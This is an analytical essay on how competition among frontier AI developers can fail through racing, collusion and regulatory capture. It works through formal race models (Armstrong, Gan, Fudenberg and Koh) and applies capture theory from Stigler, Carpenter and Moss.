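# Collusion, arms races and regulatory capture as failures of competition among AI developers

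## Three ways competition among AI developers can fail

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 the group is small: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI close to the frontier. They compete for customers, researchers, chips, electricity and the favour of governments that both buy AI and regulate it. This competition can fail in three ways. The firms may race, cutting safety work to move faster. They may collude, limiting competition at the public's expense. Or they may capture the rules and regulators meant to govern them.

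Few firms can compete because entry is so expensive. A newcomer needs a huge stock of specialised chips, the power to run them, some of the few people who have trained models at this scale, and investors who will wait years for a return. Most of the money is spent before the first customer pays, and a newcomer can't spread that cost over many customers as an established firm can. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that early movers can buy up hardware, data and talent while these are scarce.

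Competition normally benefits the public. A firm that charges too much or stops improving its product loses business to another, so prices fall towards costs, products improve, and no one company can dictate terms to everybody else. Competition can also make products safer. Askell and colleagues set out the standard result from law and economics that if firms and buyers both know how dangerous a product is, and buyers prefer safer ones, then unsafe products sell for less or not at all, and firms spend about as much on safety as society would want. Reputation and lawsuits also give firms reason to make their products safe. Competition fails when these pressures stop working or when firms find a way to escape them.

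### The race

A race is competition that rewards firms for arriving earlier, so each firm gains by moving faster than the firms would choose as a group. For example, customers who have built their work around one model find it inconvenient to switch, and a technical lead benefits a firm for as long as it stays secret.

Speed does harm when other people bear part of the risk. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered the buyers, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. The equivalent in AI is the hazard externality, the added risk of disaster that a firm's speed imposes on others and that the firm therefore does not count. Buyers cannot correct for this by paying more for careful work, partly because others are also at risk and partly because buyers cannot tell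 which work is careful, just as an airline passenger cannot inspect the flight software.

A developer may sincerely prefer that everyone test for longer and still refuse to be the only one that does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls race dynamics a "risk amplifier" because they make every other AI risk worse by pushing developers to release systems before testing them adequately. It also reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gave seven developers in summer 2025 for their preparations against existential risk. No company scored above a D. The grades don't show whether racing is the cause, because developers that didn't know how to prepare would also score poorly.

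How strong the race is depends on how much being first is worth, and Askell and colleagues are more doubtful of its value than many who cite them. Late movers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait to see what regulators do. Some of the business literature finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that holds for AI, the pressure to cut corners is weaker. Firms may also race without a finishing line, each trying to stay ahead of the others indefinitely. The pressure is then greatest when the gap is small, because a leader far in front can slow down without losing its lead. Askell and colleagues therefore analyse the more pessimistic scenarios rather than forecast what will happen. Formal race models quantify the same trade-off between speed and safety.

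### Collusion

Collusion is coordination between competitors that reduces competition on price, quantity, quality, wages or innovation. Competitors who coordinate through an explicit agreement form a cartel. The agreement need not mention prices. Rivals can agree on an output restriction, which means producing, releasing or improving less than they would under competition. For example, if no developer releases a better model this year, they can all keep charging for last year's. Antitrust law (competition law in the European Union) is the law against restraints of trade and monopolisation, and it covers such agreements.

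Rivals can also hold back from competing without any agreement, because each watches and responds to the other. This is called tacit collusion. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can read each other's signs, and each knows that the other would match a price cut within hours. Neither cuts prices, so drivers pay more than they would if the owners could not see each other's signs.

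Collusion works best under fairly specific conditions. If there are few firms, each has fewer rivals to watch and a larger share of the joint profit to protect. If prices and products are visible, rivals can respond quickly to a firm that stops cooperating, so its advantage is brief. And if firms expect to keep competing with each other, the profits they would lose in a future price war weigh against what they could gain now.

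Frontier AI has some of the conditions that make collusion easier: there are few firms, they publish their prices and test scores, and researchers move between them. But collusion would also be hard to sustain, because a big technical advance may be worth more to a firm than years of high prices, and a firm outside the group can undercut everyone by giving a model away. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since firms that buy similar chips and compete for the same customers will often charge similar amounts anyway.

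### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry or some of its firms. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, but he never used the phrase in the 1971 article that people cite for it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

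In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler asked what an industry could want from the state. The state has a power to coerce that firms lack, and an industry might use it to get four things: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter makers), and publicly enforced prices. Stigler thought control over entry usually served an industry better than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms and each recipient's share shrinks. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

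Voters put up with regulatory capture partly because they have little reason to study each rule. A traveller who prefers trains to planes can act on that preference every time he buys a ticket, but he cannot vote on each rule about trains and planes, so he leaves the rules to representatives. Producers also organise more easily than consumers, because they are a compact group with a lot at stake, while millions of consumers each lose a little. An essay on ProMarket (2021), a publication of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this second point to the economist Mancur Olson.

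Stigler's best-known statistical evidence concerned limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Railways had reason to want low limits wherever trucks threatened their business. Stigler found that limits were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks competed less with trains because rail hauls were longer. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheeled trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The rail-haul result hints at lobbying, but it is only a correlation. Stigler's more direct evidence was that Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, which could not compete with the railway.

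*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The narrow sense fits electricity companies better than AI developers, which are not monopolies and mostly have no dedicated regulator. The broad sense is too inclusive, since it covers nearly all successful lobbying, including lobbying that improves a bad rule.

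Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

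Proving capture therefore requires evidence of harm to the public interest as well as evidence of influence. Showing that a firm benefited from a rule is not enough, because every rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss make this criticism of Stigler, who proposed inferring a law's purpose from its effects.

This test can rule out claims of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the American broadcast band, and a common account blames the quiet influence of established broadcasters who wanted no new competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the record found essentially no evidence of improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

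The test will also miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit, because influence often leaves no record. And people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing on ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes that Congress has passed. That is a sensible standard for judging an agency that neglects its mandate, but it gives little help while a legislature is still writing the law, which is when companies lobby over its contents.

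Firms that capture a regulator can use it to add rules or to weaken them. Stigler described regulation that creates a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that burdens new competitors and so protects established firms. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened, or left unenforced, against the public interest. They give a persuasive reason for thinking that corrosive capture is probably more common now. Lower compliance costs help every firm in an industry, but a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others, so it is harder to get an industry to ask for one.

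Sources disagree about which of the two to expect in AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, to the benefit of incumbents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is just as sceptical of a central AI regulator, but observes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It worries more about other groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, whose livelihoods AI threatens. Technology firms' past restraint is weak evidence of how they will act now that their core product faces regulation, but it is a reason not to assume that every developer asking for rules wants to keep competitors out.

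A rule can also shut out small firms without regulatory capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument, which uses American drug approval as an example. Requiring proof that a medicine is safe and effective protects patients, but a large company can pay for that proof far more easily than a small one.

### When the cure for one failure causes another

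Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, each have a model nearly ready. Each lab can release now or spend six months testing. A lab that releases while the other waits takes $10 million of the other's business, but it also adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cause $10 billion in damage. The expected cost of that added risk is $100 million, of which the lab would bear $2 million.

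If Birch waits, Alder makes a net gain of $8 million by releasing. If Birch releases, Alder loses $10 million by waiting but only $2 million by releasing too. The payoffs are the same for Birch, so both release. Neither takes any business from the other, and the expected damage is $200 million.

So Alder and Birch agree to pace their work, which means deliberately developing more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. If the tests remove the danger and the delay costs customers $60 million, the public is $140 million better off. But by agreeing to wait, the two companies have also formed a cartel that restricts output.

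Their agreement is shaky, because each would still gain by breaking it, and a third firm, Cedar, never signed. They ask the legislature to make the six months compulsory and to grant an antitrust exemption, which is a statute or waiver that shields specified cooperation between competitors from antitrust liability. They also propose that only firms with a five-year safety record may hold a licence. This would exclude Cedar, which tests as carefully as they do but is only two years old.

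Moss and Carpenter judge whether a regulation is worth having by weighing its benefit, B, against its ordinary cost, K, and the further loss that capture causes, C. With zero as the cut-off, capture is weak when B − K − C is positive and strong when it is negative. Here B is $200 million and K is $60 million. If shutting out Cedar costs the public $40 million, the public is still better off with the law than with the race, and the legislature should remove the five-year requirement and keep the rest. If it costs $180 million, the public was better off with the race, and the legislature should repeal the law or start again.

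Nobody has numbers like these for real AI companies. The chance of an accident is in dispute, and the firms that propose a slowdown know more about the risk than the officials who must judge the proposal. The conditions that help rivals cooperate on safety also help them cooperate on price. They include high trust, little to lose if the other side cheats and little to gain from cheating, which Askell and colleagues list among the conditions for responsible development.

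Oversight by a regulator has the same problem. When firms and regulators deal with each other repeatedly, they can develop a reciprocity that *Corporations and Regulators* (2013) likens to collusion. Moss and Carpenter describe the same pattern over a longer period of American history, in which independent commissions reduced the corruption of legislatures but then came under special-interest influence themselves. They treat this as a chronic problem to manage rather than a reason to give up on regulation.

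Each of the ten cases below shows one or more of these mechanisms, with evidence that readers can check. Several come from outside AI, where courts, historians and accident investigators have had more time to establish who did what.

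## A model of three labs racing under a shared risk

Alder and Birch could only release or wait. A real lab also chooses how fast to work and how much care to take, and its choice depends on how many rivals it has, how close they are and how much it minds losing to them. Several researchers have built formal models of that choice. The models help identify what makes a race dangerous and how much difference a proposed remedy would make, though none of them can forecast a catastrophe.

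### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so a weak team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

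A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

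With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because the outcome of the race then depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that, in their model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so disaster is more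 likely when a rival is close behind. If enmity and µ are both low, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

Extra teams usually add risk, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is unlikely to be weak when there are many teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

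These results depend on the assumption that the slightest lead wins outright. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes this assumption in a model of states instead of teams. It reports that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more, and that information about rivals can increase or reduce the danger. Competitors who learn that they are far apart ease off, while those who learn that they are close have more reason to cut corners. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker than Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests, at least where luck plays a large part in who wins.

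Their model also makes a disaster equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. It therefore leaves out the lawsuits and damage to its reputation that the team responsible could face.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose their speed, rather than their precautions as teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows the labs through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

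Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so the lab chooses only the split between capability research and customers. At full speed, it gives 50% to capability research. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which would destroy the value of all three labs whichever of them caused it.

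Running a model of a given capability adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there, exposed to the remaining risk. Delay helps only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds.

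Gan measures the total danger over the period as the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. At full speed V is 0.083, or 8.3% a month, so if all three labs arrived one month later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

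V shrinks as the labs slow down, because a month of extra safety research removes roughly a twelfth of the remaining danger, and a lab that is already moving slowly has less danger left to remove. A lab will therefore keep slowing down until another month reduces the danger too little to be worth the wait. Gan calls that stopping point the lab's hurdle.

### The hurdle for a racing lab

The hurdle depends on three things. The first is impatience, which makes later payoffs worth less; Gan uses a discount rate, r, of 0.25% a month. The second is the number of labs, N, which determines the size of the hazard externality. The third is a commercial prize for leadership, which goes to one lab.

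The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. At the baseline value of 0.075 a month, a lab that arrives one year before both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three arrive together. The prize share, π, is the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to gain, and Gan sets it at one half. If each lab's business is worth B regardless of who wins, the prize is then worth 3B.

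Now suppose one of the three labs speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner.

1. Less discounting makes its payoff worth 0.25% more.
2. Its chance of the prize rises by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is worth 0.05B. The lab's stake was 2B (its business plus a one-third chance of 3B), so the better odds add 2.5%.
3. Its speed also adds to the hazard, by a third of what the industry would add if all three labs sped up together. The lab counts only its own expected loss from this, V/3, and ignores the equal losses of its two rivals.

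The lab is content with its speed when the gain equals the loss it counts, so V/3 = 2.75% and V = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. For any number of labs the condition is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The baseline hurdle of about 8.3% consists of 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest.

Under a common rule, every lab uses the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. All three arrive together, so no lab's odds of winning the prize change, and the labs jointly count the whole loss. The condition is V = r. Under this rule, the labs accept another month of delay whenever it saves more than 0.25%, while a racing lab requires 33 times as much.

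Racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule stretches the takeoff to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%, but only by lowering the research share from 50% to 0.06%, which is close to a complete halt. Computing power keeps growing in the model whatever the labs do, so even halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best possible outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

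### Which force matters more

Gan asks how much of the gap between 75% and 6% comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality. The answer depends on which one Gan removes first.

If the prize first stops depending on speed, the labs' hurdle falls to 0.75% and the chance of catastrophe to 12%. Removing the contest in this order closes 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91% of the gap. If each lab instead starts by counting the full cost of its own hazard, its hurdle falls to 2.75% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

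The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. Starting from the common rule's 0.25%, the contest alone raises the hurdle elevenfold, the externality alone triples it, and together they raise it 33-fold. Quoting the 91% as the contest's share would be misleading without saying that the contest was taken first.

The shares also depend on how dangerous full speed is. When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the gap if it goes first and 20% if it goes second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger force.

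### More labs, more risk

With two labs, the prize share rises to 0.6 because the same prize is weighed against fewer businesses, and the hurdle is 0.50% + 4.5% = 5.0%. With four labs, the prize share falls to about 0.43, but each lab has three rivals to beat, and the hurdle is 1.0% + 9.6% = 10.6%.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
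| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Four labs put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into research and leave nothing for customers. No real company could do that for long, so the last row mainly shows that the pressure has pushed research spending to the maximum the model allows.

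The table is based on the assumption that adding a lab does not by itself make the industry more dangerous. If all labs worked at the same pace, two labs would create the same total hazard as four. Gan also considers the alternative, in which each lab adds its own fixed amount of hazard. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in each case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

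*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Gan's new labs bring their own computing power, whereas in this model the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Splitting that pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

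They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why executives who warn about catastrophic risk keep investing in the technology, though they may simply be optimistic about how careful their own firm is.

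Extra resources per firm always speed up AGI, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in a concentrated industry, even though it would delay AGI. Mergers could reduce the risk in some circumstances, but they would also make collusion easier.

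### If one lab slows down

A lab worried about the race might slow down on its own. In Gan's baseline, if one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three labs. If one lab instead limits its research to 5% or 10%, the reduction is also less than a third of what the same limit on all three would achieve.

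The rivals slow a little because each now expects to win the prize about half the time instead of a third of the time. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a month's head start adds proportionately less to its stake (about 2.25% instead of 2.5%). By Gan's formula, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to roughly one in eighty.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have a more hopeful model, in which rivals respond to a credible commitment to slower development by slowing down themselves, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model with N labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a single lab's business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With three labs the threshold is three, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one lab leaves its rivals' speed unchanged.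 Nobody has measured this ratio for real developers, so we can't tell from theory whether a unilateral slowdown would make rivals slow down or speed up.

If the labs jointly promised to slow down, each would gain by secretly speeding up, because at the common rule's pace a month of delay saves only 0.25%, far below a racing lab's hurdle of 8.3%. Gan therefore concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold. That conclusion applies to labs that choose one research share for the whole period. Repeated games, in which firms observe and respond to each other, allow other outcomes.

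Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces the risk less than it first appears. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But at that pace, each month of delay would then reduce the risk by less, so the labs would speed up and the chance would fall only to 66%. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six companies signed in September 2026.

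### If every lab publishes at once

Gan finds one arrangement besides a common rule that removes the pressure to race, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead. The hazard externality also disappears, because each lab's research now moves the shared arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the arrival date against the hazard as the industry would, and the condition is again V = r.

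This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information generally increased the danger. In their model, two teams that know they are equally strong both drop all precautions. Those teams learn about each other's strength and can still win by skimping on safety, whereas in Gan's arrangement all the labs share any advance immediately, so none can win by hurrying.

Gan describes the result as a benchmark and lists how reality falls short of it. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does. Labs may also keep some of their research private, which gives them a reason to race on that part. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too. Another problem is that Gan averages the labs' research, so in the model three labs that pool their discoveries advance no faster than one working alone. Real pooling would probably speed all of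 them up. The argument is also about capability findings, which companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep secret, and publishing them openly could give dangerous capabilities to people outside the industry.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, but takes responsibility for the results. The derivation of the hurdle is short enough to check by hand, so it is less of a worry than the inputs.

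The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group, which forecasts AI development, offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and called itself "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan took a fourth number from the same example, a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation, and used it to estimate how much a month of safety research achieves. That estimate therefore depends on a guess about a regime that has never existed. If the labs learned nothing about safety from delay, V would be negative at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

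Gan also assumes that labs race at 50%, rather than deriving that figure from the model, and chooses κ so that the labs will pick it. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75% of an 8.3% hurdle. Gan attributes the rest to the contest, though it could equally come from investor pressure, the need for revenue or a difference of opinion about the risk. If full speed carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, Gan's labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5 to 10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable, because they don't assume a fast takeoff as Gan does, but similar beliefs among a lab's leaders would explain its hurry without a commercial prize.

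Calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. No value of κ then makes 50% research an equilibrium, because each month spent at a given level is so dangerous that hurrying through becomes attractive. Periods this short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. When Gan keeps κ at its baseline value and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, the labs race at the 95% limit, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90% of the gap.

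Labs in the model also can't learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that when they can, competing firms may hold back and wait to learn from a rival's deployment, so that too few of them enter the market. In that paper, first-mover advantages can still push firms to deploy too early, especially if their systems are similar. Askell and colleagues' doubts about the value of being first also suggest that firms may have reason to wait.

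The model's most serious gap as a guide to policy is that it leaves out customers. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, as a cartel would. Delay reduces that payoff only through the discount rate, so the model treats 51 extra months as a small loss. It leaves out the harm to patients who wait longer for a medicine and firms that wait longer for a better tool. It also leaves out what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to go even slower. Gan acknowledges both omissions.

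The answer is very sensitive to the model's inputs. If each month of delay meant losing 2.75% of what is at stake instead of 0.25%, the best common rule on Gan's own curve would allow 3.1% research, the takeoff period would last about 37 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that it proves an antitrust exemption harmless.

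## When rivals hold back without a contract: two models and an experiment

In the models of Gan, Armstrong and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each developer chooses only once. Real companies can watch each other and change course, so they might hold back from racing without signing anything, as the two petrol station owners did from cutting prices.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia University, ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two developers that care only about profit could hold back without a contract. They wrote the paper after the heads of several AI companies publicly backed slower development.

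### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. If g = 0.5, they can keep up with firms that develop at half speed.

There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

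A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so if both firms race, both profits grow at α − β. If both pace along the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) of growth, at the price of the hazard. With a constant hazard λ, pacing together is at least as profitable once

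λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose g = 0.5 and α − β = 10% a year. Racing together gives 10% growth and pacing together gives 5%, so the cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year. With a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, since 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. Racing is worth 12.5 times if the hazard is 3% a year, but only 7.7 times if it is 8%.

### Why preferring restraint is not enough

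At a hazard of 8%, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each would still like to race while the other paces. Let α be 20% and β be 10%, and suppose for now that neither firm ever reacts to the other. The table gives the value to one firm in multiples of its current annual profit.

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always paces | 10 | 4.3 |
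| Firm always races | 12.5 | 7.7 |

As with Alder and Birch, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both firms end up with 7.7 instead of 10.

Now suppose each firm paces until either one speeds up, and then races forever. If the rival sees the change at once, a firm that speeds up gets 7.7 instead of 12.5, so each firm keeps pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can also hold with a shorter punishment, in which a firm that falls behind races only until it has caught up.

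There are three regions, depending on the hazard:

- **Only racing**, below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5% a year in the example. A firm that races is sure of at least the value of racing together, whatever its rival does. Its own capability sets the risk, and a slower rival only increases its profit. Pacing offers less than that, so it cannot last.
- **Racing or pacing**, from there up to (1 − g)α, or 10% a year. Slowing down pays if the rival will do the same, but not if the rival races regardless.
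- **Only pacing**, above (1 − g)α. A firm that is ahead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows, because the spell of safety is worth more than the part of its lead that it loses.

If the hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant hazard, and the same cutoffs apply. The regions describe firms that respond only to current positions.

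In the middle region, one firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. If the rival races throughout, the slowdown leaves the firm about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm believes about the other.

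Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.8 they fall to 2% and 4% a year, because firms that pace can then move almost as fast as firms that race. Better safety research made Gan's labs speed up, but here it can also make restraint sustainable.

Restraint has to start early, though, because firms already far above the threshold would give up growth by pausing while still bearing the risk. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years.

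The example's growth rates are also low for AI. If racing together made profits grow at 100% a year, the hazard would have to reach 50% a year before the firms preferred to pace. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to others.

This kind of restraint is tacit collusion over the speed of development, even when it prevents a disaster. The model assumes that α exceeds β. If a firm's progress mostly took business from its rival, β could be larger than α, and the cutoff would be negative. Two firms would then profit from holding back even a perfectly safe technology. The model leaves out customers, so we cannot use it to judge whether they would be better off with the slower pace.

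### Hidden internal models

The threat of a race works best if each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers have internal models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival learns of the capability only at deployment, when it also starts to affect profits and risk.

A firm can now race for a period L before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival cannot close if both continue at full speed. This lead raises the firm's profits until a disaster strikes, so a longer L makes cheating more attractive.

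In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is below a maximum. With the example's numbers, that maximum is about eight years for a hazard of 8% a year, one year for a hazard of 5.5%, and ten weeks for a hazard of 5.1%. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when firms only just prefer pacing to racing. If every rate in the example were five times higher, the maximum lags would be five times shorter.

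In the top region, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm that races alone does not gain even if its rival never reacts. But with any lag, two firms that are level can also remain stuck in a race, however high the hazard. If one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the firm that slowed gives up profit without reducing the risk.

Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices, inside the company. They name the non-profit METR as a possible example. In their model, this helps only if the rival learns that a firm has sped up, so an evaluator that reported only to the company would not be enough. Sharing that much information between competitors could also make ordinary collusion easier.

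### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written by the same economists roughly two months earlier, studies a more drastic choice. Two firms develop a technology at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

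At each moment, a firm compares the percentage gain in its future profits from further development with the hazard. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, this comparison sets two limits on how far they take development.

The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would advance no further. This belief is too optimistic while the rival is still advancing. If continuing is not worthwhile even under that belief, a firm can safely stop, because its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

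The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from advancing further. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

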